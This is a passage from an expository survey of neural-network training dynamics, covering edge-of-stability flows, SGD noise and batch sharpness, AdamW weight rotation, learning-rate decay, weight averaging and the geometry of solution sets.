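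Rod Flow treats two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod. The vector from the midpoint to one end, δ, reverses at every step, so no smooth curve can follow it, but its square changes slowly enough for a differential equation. The midpoint moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends. In one dimension with curvature S, and with the midpoint at the minimum, the length obeys

d(δ²)/dt = (½η²S² − 2)δ²

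so the rod grows exactly when S exceeds 2/η. The method evaluates the loss at the ends of the rod, where the weights actually are, and needs no Taylor expansion around the centre. In its first tests Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on two other architectures. Regis and Chewi had to start it after the oscillation had settled down, because it could not follow the turbulent onset.

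*Edge Flow* (2026) also gives the amplitude its own equation. This makes the amplitude lag behind the sharpness, and the lag reproduces the sharpness's initial overshoot and damped swings around 2/η. The central flow reproduces neither because it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η.

In their later paper, Regis and Chewi correct Rod Flow so that it also follows the onset, and argue that the central flow is Rod Flow averaged over the cycles of rising and falling sharpness. They checked this on a network with two eigenvalues at the threshold. The rod pointed in one direction at any moment, but over a couple of hundred steps it swung back and forth within the plane of the two steep directions. Its covariance nearly matched the central flow's when averaged over 250 steps. The normalized distance between them, where zero means identical, was 0.06, down from 0.69 for a single step.

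The paper also compares both flows with gradient descent on three networks of about 31,000 to 157,000 weights, each trained on 5,000 images. Both flows stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. On one network, the comparison continued until three eigenvalues had reached the threshold. The error grew about tenfold when the second eigenvalue reached it and doubled when the third did, but remained far smaller than that of gradient flow. The paper extends both methods to Adam and AdamW, optimizers that scale the step separately for each weight. With their usual momentum setting of 0.9, the threshold becomes 38/η, for a sharpness that accounts for this scaling.

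### The threshold with small batches

Under SGD the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches make it level off lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identify a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it Batch Sharpness:

E[gᵀH_B g] / E‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient on a batch and H_B is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. To second order, a step with learning rate η changes the loss on that batch by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀH_B g. When Batch Sharpness reaches 2/η, steps therefore no longer reduce, on average, even the loss on the batch used to compute them. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near that value across a range of batch sizes and learning rates.

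SGD can oscillate because the loss is sharply curved, but it also oscillates around the bottom of a gentle valley when gradients differ between batches. The balance that keeps the loss level under SGD can be rearranged as E[gᵀHg]/‖∇L‖² = 2/η, where H is the Hessian on all the data. Andreyev and Beneventano point out that this holds for either kind of oscillation, so finding 2/η there gives no information about the curvature. To tell the two apart, they raised the learning rate or cut the batch size midway through training. After such a change, oscillation due to noise widens and settles again, whereas oscillation due to curvature makes the loss shoot up. In their runs, the loss shot up only if they made the change after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η.

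Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness settles lower. To offset progressive sharpening, the squared oscillation must still average 2α/β. Batch noise now adds η²σ_u² to it at every step, where σ_u² is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. For the total to stay constant the oscillation must otherwise shrink, and for that the sharpness has to be below 2/η. If the sharpness is 2/η − Δ, the shrinkage per step is about 2ηΔ · 2α/β. Setting this equal to the added noise gives

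Δ = ηβσ_u² / (4α)

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. The formula implies that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/b for batch size b, an exponent of −1, but the fitted exponent for the fully connected network was −1.27. The derivation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the sharpness and the oscillation vary independently. The predicted size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures α, so the experiments support the trend with batch size better than the exact formula.

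Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, take a statistical route and derive equations for the mean and covariance of the weights over many training runs. With full batches their equations reproduce the central flow. With small batches, variation in curvature from one batch to the next lowers the threshold. For a single weight with a quadratic loss, stability requires

h + Var(h)/h < 2/η

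where h is the average curvature and Var(h) its variance across batches. If the standard deviation is half the average, the highest stable curvature at η = 0.01 falls from 200 to 160. In a small network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the equations gave the total variance of the weights to within 10% at low and moderate noise. They failed at high noise, where a few runs strayed very far from the rest.

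Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, widens the difference between full and small batches. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), momentum of strength β raises the threshold to 2(1 + β)/η without batch noise and lowers it to 2(1 − β)/η when noise dominates. At the common value of β = 0.9, the second threshold is 1/19 of the first.

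### Why scale-invariant weights cannot rest under weight decay

Weights whose overall length does not affect the loss, such as those feeding into batch normalization, are called scale-invariant. Because the gradient is perpendicular to them, it drops out when one takes the dot product of w with the condition for a stationary point under weight decay, ∇L(w) + λw = 0:

w · (∇L(w) + λw) = λ‖w‖² = 0

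This is the whole proof in *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* that no nonzero w can be stationary.

With weight decay, scale invariance also brings training to the edge of stability. Halving the length of w doubles the gradient and quadruples the sharpness. When full-batch gradient descent has almost found the best direction for w, the gradient is tiny, but weight decay still multiplies the length of w by 1 − ηλ at every step. With ηλ = 0.0001, the sharpness then doubles about every 3,500 steps until it reaches 2/η and w starts to oscillate. Each step of the oscillation is perpendicular to w and makes it longer, which lowers the sharpness again. Weight decay thus steadily pushes the sharpness up, which nothing does in the two-weight network.

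### The rate of rotation under AdamW

With small batches, noise supplies perpendicular steps all the time, and the length of w settles where growth and decay balance. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, work out this balance for several optimizers. Their main case is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Leaving out small corrections, its update is

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

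where m is a running average of recent gradients and v a running average of their squares, both kept separately for each weight. The setting β₁ determines how much of the old m carries over to the next step. Dividing by √v removes the scale of the gradient.

AdamW has no fixed point for scale-invariant weights either. If w stayed constant under full-batch training, m would equal the gradient g, and √v would equal |g|. The update would then require g/|g| + λw = 0 for every weight. Scale invariance makes g · w = 0, so multiplying by g and summing over the weights gives Σ|g| = 0. The gradient would therefore have to be zero, and so would w.

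To find the length at which w settles, Kosson and colleagues assume that batch noise dominates, so that successive gradients are independent and the weights perform a random walk. Consider a neuron with C incoming weights. Each gradient enters m and contributes to many later updates. Its total contribution has a mean squared length of η²C and is perpendicular to w on average. Meanwhile weight decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Together,

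E‖w‖² ← (1 − ηλ)² E‖w‖² + η²C

Setting the two sides equal and neglecting the tiny term η²λ² gives the equilibrium length

‖w‖ = √(ηC / 2λ)

In any single step, m averages over many independent gradients, which partly cancel. The mean squared length of the step is therefore smaller, η²C(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). Dividing by ‖w‖² and taking the square root gives the average angle through which w turns per step:

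√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

In this model, all neurons turn at the same rate, which depends only on settings that the trainer chooses, not on C or the size of the gradient.

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the typical size of a single weight is √(η/2λ), or about 0.07, and the neuron turns by about 0.0032 radians per step, just under 0.2 degrees. Over 10,000 steps these angles add up to 32 radians, or about five full turns, but most of that movement cancels because the steps point in random directions.

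At each step, weight decay multiplies what is left of the original vector by 1 − ηλ, and the rest of the update adds a vector unrelated to it. After t steps, a fraction of about e^(−ηλt) remains. Because the length of w stays the same, this fraction is also the expected cosine between the old and new directions. After 1/(ηλ) = 10,000 steps the cosine is 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. After 30,000 steps it is 0.05, or 87 degrees, so the neuron's direction is nearly perpendicular to the original one.

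Kosson and colleagues tested the predicted rotation per step by training the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2, both at a constant learning rate. In the scale-invariant layers of both networks, the rotation converged to the predicted rate. They then removed weight decay from AdamW, kept the length of each neuron's weight vector fixed and rotated the vector at the predicted average rate. GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 on web text, the same as with ordinary AdamW. With neither weight decay nor control of the rotation, the loss was 3.21. A small image classifier reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with controlled rotation, compared with 92.2% with AdamW and 91.1% with no weight decay. Most of the benefit of weight decay in these networks therefore seems to come from its effect on the rate of rotation.

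### Where real training departs from the random walk

Real gradients contain signal as well as noise. If the loss pulls a neuron back whenever it strays from a useful direction, the neuron jitters around that direction instead of drifting away. The angle per step may hardly change, because noise still determines the size of individual steps. The measured rotation rates therefore support the formula for the angle per step but do not confirm that neurons drift to unrelated directions in about 10,000 steps. A scale-invariant neuron's contribution to the output depends only on its direction, so a network whose neurons all drifted independently to unrelated directions would lose what it had learned. As long as performance holds up, something must restrain or coordinate the rotation.

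The balance also takes time to establish. In the example above, the squared length of w approaches its equilibrium over roughly 1/(2ηλ) = 5,000 steps. Until then, neurons that are too short turn faster than the formula gives, and those that are too long turn more slowly. In one translation model, weight decay was so weak that training ended before it had much effect. When Kosson and colleagues imposed the equilibrium rotation on this model from the start, its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 34.6 to 20.0. Adjusting the weight decay brought it back to 34.7.

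Learning-rate schedules also disturb the balance late in training. The equilibrium length falls as η falls, but the weights cannot shrink fast enough to keep up, because the decay per step, ηλ, falls as well. The weights are then longer than their equilibrium length and turn more slowly than the formula gives.

Many weights are also only partly scale-invariant. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the gradient has a component along w, which partly counteracted weight decay and slowed the rotation. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* lists transformers among the networks with scale-invariant weights. Kosson and colleagues disagree, and they added an extra normalization of the weights to GPT-2 for their main test. Without it, they found that the rotation rate was often still close to the one the formula predicts. The proof that no stationary point exists requires exact scale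 invariance, so it does not extend to partly scale-invariant weights. A standard transformer may therefore have stationary points even if its weights rotate at nearly the predicted rate.

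## Gradient noise, learning-rate decay and weight averaging

Batch noise can keep weights moving even when the learning rate is well below the stability threshold and nothing makes the weights rotate. How far they move in each direction depends on the curvature and the noise strength in that direction.

### The spread around a minimum

Take a single weight x with loss ½hx². On each batch the gradient is hx + ξ, where ξ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance s². One step of SGD gives

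x ← (1 − ηh)x − ηξ

The noise is independent of x, so the variances add. If x has variance V before the step, it has variance (1 − ηh)²V + η²s² afterwards. In a steady state the two are equal, which gives

V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

With h = s = 1, the variance is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, at η = 0.1 and about 0.005 at η = 0.01. The typical distance from the minimum, √V, falls from 0.23 to 0.07. The average loss exceeds its minimum by

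½hV = ηs² / (2(2 − ηh))

which is 0.026 at the higher rate and 0.0025 at the lower one. A constant learning rate therefore leaves the loss hovering at a fixed height above the minimum, and a tenfold cut in the rate lowers that height about tenfold.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the exact spread for any number of weights, with or without momentum. Most earlier work replaced the separate steps with a continuous-time equation, which gives a variance of V = ηs²/(2h). The two formulas nearly agree at small learning rates, but only the exact one grows without limit as η approaches 2/h. With h = s = 1 and η = 1.9, the exact variance is 19 and the continuous-time estimate is 0.95. Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each with h = s = 1, and the variance across runs matched the exact formula at all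 stable learning rates.

Larger batches reduce the noise. If the examples in a batch are drawn independently, s² is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the batch size b. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out the consequences for many weights. At small learning rates the spread is proportional to η/b, so doubling the batch size narrows it about as much as halving the learning rate.

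### Flat directions

In a flat direction h is zero, so the update is x ← x − ηξ and the variance of x grows by η²s² at every step. With s = 1 and η = 0.1, the variance reaches 100 after 10,000 steps, which means x is typically about 10 from its starting point. If real networks had noise like this in all their flat directions, their weights would wander arbitrarily far from where they started.

Gradient noise often doesn't move the weights along flat directions, because what makes a direction flat also removes the noise from it. By the chain rule, the gradient on one example is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If moving the weights in some direction changes none of the outputs on the training data, the second factor has no component in that direction for any example, so no batch can push the weights that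 way. In the two-weight network, every gradient is a multiple of (b, a), which is perpendicular to the direction (a, −b) of the solution curve.

The number of training examples also limits how many independent directions the noise can have. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, point out that with N examples the covariance matrix of the gradient noise has rank at most N − 1. A network with ten million weights and 50,000 training examples therefore has no noise in more than 9.9 million independent directions, although these directions change as the weights move.

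Some flat directions do have noise, because the loss can be flat on average when some examples push a weight up and others push it down equally hard. The weight then performs a random walk. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that noise of order η or less in flat directions still leaves a finite spread, while much stronger noise produces an unbounded walk. In the one-weight model above, however, any constant noise in an exactly flat direction makes the spread grow without limit. Keeping the spread finite requires some restoring force that the model leaves out.

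There are thus four cases:

| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Curved direction | Weights fluctuate with variance V | Weights settle at the minimum |
| Flat direction | Weights wander without limit | Weights stay where they are |

Barbieri and colleagues combine the two cases in the top row. They prove that, for a quadratic loss with constant noise in only some directions, the distribution of the weights becomes Gaussian in the noisy directions and shrinks to a point in the others. They also prove that a stationary distribution exists for more general losses. One condition is that the loss rises steeply enough far from the origin in every direction. The two-weight network violates this condition because its loss is zero along the curve ab = 1, even far from the origin. Adding weight decay restores the condition.

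### Slow drift along the set of solutions

Noise that only pushes the weights off the solution set can still make them move along it. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies this effect with label noise, a fresh random error added to the correct answer at every step.

Suppose the target in the two-weight network is 1 + δ or 1 − δ with equal probability. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the output minus the target. Near the solution curve, r² averages slightly more than δ², so a² − b² keeps shrinking and the weights move slowly towards the flattest solution, (1, 1). From (2, ½), with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, a² − b² falls from 3.75 to about 1.4 in 40,000 steps, and the sharpness falls from 4.25 to about 2.4. A displacement off the curve decays in about 25 steps. Halving the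 learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed to move the same distance along the curve.

As in full-batch oscillation, the fluctuations across the valley produce an average push towards places where it is less steep.

Blanc and colleagues prove a general version for networks trained with squared error. A solution with zero training error attracts the weights exactly when, among all such solutions, it is a local minimum of

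R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ, θ)‖²

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over the n training examples. R measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. In the two-weight network it equals a² + b², the sharpness.

In one experiment, the task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a much longer time proportional to 1/η². In another experiment, a small ReLU network fitted a curve through points in a plane. The curve's length ended at about 5.2 without label noise and about 4.3 with it. The network fitted the points almost perfectly in both cases, so the training loss did not show that the function between the points was still changing.

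The analysis by Blanc and colleagues covers about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move a distance of about η^0.4, which vanishes as η goes to zero. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extends the analysis to about η^(−2) steps, long enough for the weights to move a distance that does not vanish. At η = 0.001, this means a million steps instead of about 63,000.

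They separate a fast movement from a slow one. Across the solution set, the weights reach a steady spread after roughly 1/η steps. Along it nothing pulls them back, so even a tiny push of order η² per step adds up. In the limit of small η, noise along the solution set causes random diffusion, and noise across it causes a systematic drift. Label noise has only the second effect, because its covariance is δ²H, where H is the Hessian, and H is zero in directions along the set. The weights then follow

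dθ/dt = −¼η²δ² ∇tr(H)

where t counts steps, tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures, and only the part of the gradient that lies along the solution set counts.

Li, Wang and Arora also show that this drift can help a model learn. They consider a linear model with d inputs, of which only κ matter, and in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. With label noise, SGD finds the right coefficients from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, from any starting weights outside a set of measure zero. Gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, gradient descent from such weights still has an expected error at least 90% as large as the error from always predicting zero.

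The proofs assume that the solutions form a smooth surface and that the learning rate is tiny. They also rely on noise that ordinary training may lack. If a network fits every example exactly and the labels have no added noise, the gradient is zero on every batch and the drift stops. Blanc and colleagues suggest that hard-to-fit data may act like label noise, but they leave the question open.

### Wandering in trained image classifiers

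In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) measured how far the weights of trained networks move when training continues. They took five standard image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, three VGGs and two ResNets, and trained them for ten more epochs with the settings from the end of the original training. For the ResNets, these were a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 256 and momentum of 0.9.

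The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point kept growing in proportion to k^c, where k is the number of steps. An ordinary random walk has c = 1, and diffusion with any other value of c is called anomalous. Successive movements tend to continue in the same direction when c is above 1 and to cancel when it is below 1.

In further runs of two epochs with ResNet-18, Kunin and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum one at a time, with 20 values of each. Their theory treats the loss as a quadratic bowl and the noise covariance as proportional to the Hessian. It gives the mean squared length of a step as

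η²σ² tr(H) / (S(1 − β²))

where S is the batch size, β the momentum and σ² the strength of the noise. After they had estimated σ² tr(H) from a single run, the formula matched the step lengths in all the others. Each of the three settings also changed the exponent c. Surprisingly, higher learning rates gave lower exponents. In the theory this happens because the weights oscillate more in steep directions and undo part of their own movement.

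In a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, this growth cannot continue forever. With momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.0001 is roughly equivalent to 0.001 without momentum, so the weights need about 1,000/h steps to reach their steady spread along a direction of curvature h. Ten epochs of ImageNet take about 50,000 steps. The weights were therefore still spreading at the end along directions with curvature below about 0.02, and these directions behaved like flat ones. Kunin and colleagues also found that the fitted exponent rose with the length of the run, so a single power law does not fully describe the movement.

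### White noise, Gaussian noise and temperature

The simplest models treat SGD noise as Gaussian and white, meaning equally strong in every direction and independent from one step to the next. If it also has the same strength everywhere in weight space, then at small learning rates the stationary distribution is proportional to

exp(−L(θ)/T), with T = ηs²/2

Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution and T the temperature. High-loss weights are rare, but a higher learning rate makes them more common. Researchers have objected to each of the model's assumptions.

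Kunin and colleagues compared two directions in ResNet-18, one with a sixth of the curvature of the other, and the path of the weights covered both about equally. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the variance would be six times larger in the flatter one. The spread formula predicts nearly equal variance if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. With s² = ch, where c is now a constant, V becomes ηc/(2 − ηh), which is nearly the same in all curved directions when η is small. The comparison was visual and involved only one network.

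The noise also varies with the position of the weights. In the early 1990s, Leen and Moody's *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* analysed a linear model trained on one example at a time. As the weights move away from the optimum, the model's errors grow, and so does the noise. The stationary distribution therefore has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and 200,000 simulated values confirmed its shape. It approaches a Gaussian only at very low learning rates. According to *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), researchers had until then solved only two minimal models exactly with the true noise covariance.

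Other critics, cited by Kunin and colleagues, argue that very large gradients occur too often for the noise to be Gaussian and that successive batches are not independent. The first objection matters less for the typical spread than for rare events, such as a jump out of a valley. The formula of Liu and colleagues for the spread requires only that the noise have a finite variance, but the probability of a rare event depends on the tails of the distribution.

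Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, measure a temperature T instead of assuming a particular kind of noise. They propose that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimizes the free energy U − TS, where U is the average loss and S is now the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread. They trained two sizes of a scale-invariant network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates, then calculated T from how loss and entropy changed together across these rates.

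In the small network, which could not fit all the images, loss and entropy levelled off at most learning rates, and T rose steadily with the rate. The large network behaved the same way at rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates its loss and entropy kept falling, and T decayed towards zero. This agrees with the four cases in the table above, because the gradient noise vanishes as a network that can fit every example approaches a solution.

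The support for the free-energy hypothesis is weaker than it may look. The calculation chooses T so that the free energy is lowest at the observed point, so it tests only whether such a T exists and rises with the learning rate. The entropy estimate also comes from windows of just 1,000 weight settings in a high-dimensional space.

A later paper from the same group adds weight decay. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, assume white noise of variance σ² on the unit sphere and derive both a Gibbs distribution for the direction of the d weights and a fixed length r. The two results combine into

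λ · r²/2 = ½(d − 1) · T

This has the form of the ideal gas law, with weight decay λ as the pressure, r²/2 as the volume and ησ²/(2r²) as the temperature. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore lowers the temperature tenfold at first, but r² then gradually shrinks by a factor of √10, which raises the temperature to about a third of its original value. The paper reports that entropy in real networks varied with the learning rate and weight decay as the theory predicts, even though real gradient noise is not white.

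### Learning-rate decay and the river valley

Training recipes usually lower the learning rate towards the end. In a curved direction, this shrinks the spread V and brings the weights closer to the bottom, but the smaller steps also slow progress in any direction with a steady slope.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen et al., 2024) describes this trade-off by picturing the loss landscape as a steep-sided valley with a river running gently downhill along the bottom. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate at the start, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it quickly at the end. During the constant phase, the weights bounce between the hillsides as they move down the river. During the decay phase, they sink to the river and the loss drops sharply.

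A loss with two weights reproduces the effect:

L(x, y) = ½x² − 0.01y

Here x runs across the valley and y along the river. Suppose the gradient has noise of variance 1 in x and none in y. At η = 0.1, travel along the river lowers the loss by 0.1 over 10,000 steps, while bouncing across the valley adds 0.026. At η = 0.01, travel lowers the loss by only 0.01 and bouncing adds 0.0025. The higher rate therefore reaches a much lower loss over those 10,000 steps, despite the extra bouncing. If the rate then drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.024, and 95% of this fall happens within 150 steps. Travel along the river lowers the loss by only 0.00015 in those steps.

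So the sudden drop in loss during decay mostly reveals progress made before the decay began. Wen and colleagues used this idea to obtain several finished models from a single run. They lowered the learning rate, saved the model, then raised the rate again and continued training from the saved weights. In their experiments with language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, this worked better than the ordinary warmup-stable-decay schedule and repeated cosine cycles.

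In this picture, learning-rate decay lets the weights approach a minimum across the valley, but they stop moving along the river only because the steps become too small, while the loss still slopes in that direction. The smaller step size can account for most of the slowdown. In Hu and colleagues' image generator, the weights moved about 80 times more slowly after a hundredfold cut in the learning rate.

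### Weight averaging

Averaging the weights over many steps removes much of the noise without lowering the learning rate. If one adds up the updates of the one-weight model over m steps, the average position comes out as

x̄ = −ξ̄/h − (x_m − x₀)/(ηhm)

where ξ̄ is the average noise. In a long window the last term is negligible, and the variance of x̄ is about s²/(h²m). The learning rate has dropped out. With h = s = 1 and m = 1,000, the variance is about 0.001 and the excess loss 0.0005. At η = 0.1, a single weight setting has an excess loss of 0.026.

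Small fluctuations in many directions add up to a large effect on the whole network. With a variance of 0.005 in each of a million directions, the weights almost always stay about 71 units from the centre, though their average over training steps can lie much closer.

A long window has a drawback in the river valley, because the average lies about half a window behind the latest weights. In the example above at η = 0.1, this lag adds 0.005 to the loss for a window of 1,000 steps, still far less than averaging removes. For a window of 10,000 steps, it adds 0.05, more than averaging can remove. The best window is about 300 steps.

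Averaging is also closely related to learning-rate decay. In an average of four successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the first update in the window is present in all four, the next in three, and so on. The average therefore scales the updates by 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly. The match is not exact, because with a real decay the later gradients would be computed at different points.

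Weight averaging is older than deep learning, but stochastic weight averaging made it popular for neural networks. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) averaged weights that SGD visited late in training at a constant or cyclical learning rate. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of three trained classifiers by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. They concluded that SGD tends to travel around the edge of a region of good weights, while the average falls inside it.

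Developers of large language models now use the same method, which they call checkpoint merging. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on an open model trained on 25 trillion tokens, describes merging throughout the run. While the learning rate was constant, benchmark scores fluctuated between checkpoints. The team averaged recent checkpoints over three window lengths, tested each average and kept the best. This gave stronger models during that phase, though taking the best of three noisy scores exaggerates the advantage somewhat. It also removed the need for separate decay runs to check how well training was going. The advantage narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, as one would expect if merging and decay remove the same fluctuations. The final base model was still a merge, over a window of 500 billion tokens.

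*WSM* (2025) replaces the decay phase with checkpoint merging. It reports gains over a standard warmup-stable-decay schedule of 3.5% on the MATH benchmark, 2.9% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 5.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

These gains are evidence that the weights had not reached a fixed point, because at a fixed point all the checkpoints would be identical and averaging would change nothing. The loss also cannot be completely flat between the checkpoints, because then their average would be no better than the individual checkpoints. The loss surface is most likely a bowl or valley with the checkpoints scattered up its sides.

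That conclusion holds only for the part of weight space that one run crosses within the averaging window. In the two-weight network, the solutions (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909) are close together, and their average has a loss of about 0.000003. The solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) are farther apart on the same zero-loss curve, and their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.16. The acceptable region as a whole can therefore be non-convex even when averaging succeeds, and two solutions with a poor average may still lie in the same connected region.

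## The shape of the set of good solutions

In the two-weight network, the settings with zero loss form a curve, because fitting the one training example imposes one equation, ab = 1, and leaves one dimension of freedom. The same counting works for any network with more weights than training examples.

### Counting dimensions

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves the count as a theorem. Let n now be the number of weights and d the number of training examples, with n > d. Each example contributes an equation fᵢ(θ) = 0, where fᵢ is the network's output on that example minus the target. Each smooth equation normally reduces the dimension of the solution set by one, so the set of zero-loss settings has dimension n − d. At each point in this set, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues, just as the two-weight network's Hessian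 has one of each.

To fit d training examples exactly, a network with n weights and ℓ outputs has to satisfy ℓ equations per example, so its solution set has dimension n − ℓd. If a network with ten million weights and ten outputs fits 50,000 images exactly, its solution set has 9.5 million dimensions.

The theorem requires distinct inputs, a smooth activation function and a loss, such as squared error, that is zero exactly when every output matches its target. It also holds only "generically", meaning that the targets may first need an arbitrarily small change. If the target in the two-weight network is 0, the solutions are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which do not form a smooth curve at the origin, where they cross. Changing the target to 0.001 makes the solutions a smooth hyperbola again.

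The solution set can also be empty. A network that multiplies its input by three weights a, b and c cannot map 1 to 1 and 2 to 2.001, because the two examples require different values of abc. If the second target is 2, both equations reduce to abc = 1, and the solutions form a two-dimensional surface, although n − d is 1. Cooper proves that solutions exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) notes that real networks are usually narrower than this, but suggests that exact solutions should exist at much smaller widths.

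Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, study a network with nine weights that computes the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The output neuron is a sigmoid, which never reaches 0 or 1, so no setting of the weights has zero loss, and the weights keep drifting while the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, exact solutions would exist, and subtracting the four examples from the nine weights would give the dimension of the solution set, 9 − 4 = 5.

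Yang and colleagues list five settings that solve the task to a good approximation. In one of them, the first hidden neuron responds when both inputs are 0 and the second responds unless both are 1. In another, each hidden neuron responds to one of the two mixed cases. They find that the settings with almost zero loss form a continuous set.

Fitting the training data is a weaker requirement than working well on new data. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) notes that most zero-loss settings of an overparameterized network generalize badly, and treats those that generalize well as a separate set with its own geometry. Comparing the number of weights with the amount of training data also doesn't establish a solution set for a language model trained on far more tokens than it has weights, such as the one Defazio trained. Such a model can still have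 flat directions, because some changes to the weights don't change the function it computes, whatever the data.

### Changes that leave the function alone

In the two-weight network, replacing (a, b) with (αa, b/α) for a positive α moves the weights along their branch of the curve without changing what the network computes. Every hidden ReLU neuron allows the same rescaling of its incoming and outgoing weights, because multiplying its input by a positive α multiplies its output by α. Each one therefore contributes one flat direction, at both good and bad weight settings. Weight decay removes this flatness because it adds a penalty proportional to a² + b², which is smallest on the curve at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

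Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, also preserves the function. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, or more than 10^1,166. By themselves, these copies are separate points rather than a continuous set, and they can lie far apart.

Transformers have further symmetries. An attention head compares tokens using the product of two matrices, called query and key. If you multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix, you can undo the effect in the key matrix, and the same works for the two matrices that produce the head's output. With 64 dimensions per head, this gives 2 × 64² = 8,192 flat directions per head. The 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, so these symmetries alone give it nearly 1.2 million flat directions.

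Earlier work had proved that, apart from exceptional weight settings, a standard attention layer has no symmetries beyond these and the reordering of heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) works out the full set of symmetries for attention with rotary position encoding, now the usual way to represent word order. This encoding inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices, so only transformations that commute with the rotation still cancel. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of flat directions from 4,096 to 64.

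Other changes preserve the function only on inputs that occur in the data. If a pixel is black in every image, its weights have no effect on the network's output for those images, though they would matter for an image in which it was white. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which researchers have deliberately broken the permutation symmetry, for instance by fixing some weights at random values. If the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions, a neuron that lacks one input can often recover it from correlated ones. Different neurons can then still swap roles with little change in the network's output on the data, so large families of nearly equivalent solutions remain.

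These symmetries do not account for all the differences between good solutions. Two networks related by an exact symmetry would give every image the same label. In *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, Im, Tao and Branson (2016) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights with different optimizers, and any two of the resulting networks disagreed on about 8% of the validation images. Each network was wrong on about 11%, so two of them could have disagreed on at most about 22%.

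### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Cooper's theorem gives the dimension of the solution set but does not establish whether the set is connected. In the two-weight network, the set has two separate pieces. Any path from (1, 1) in one piece to (−1, −1) in the other must pass through a point where a or b is zero, and the loss there is ½.

A second hidden neuron removes this barrier. Let the network multiply its input by a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and write its weights as (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂). Starting from (1, 1, 0, 0), it can hand the work over to the second neuron along

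(√(1−t), √(1−t), √t, √t)

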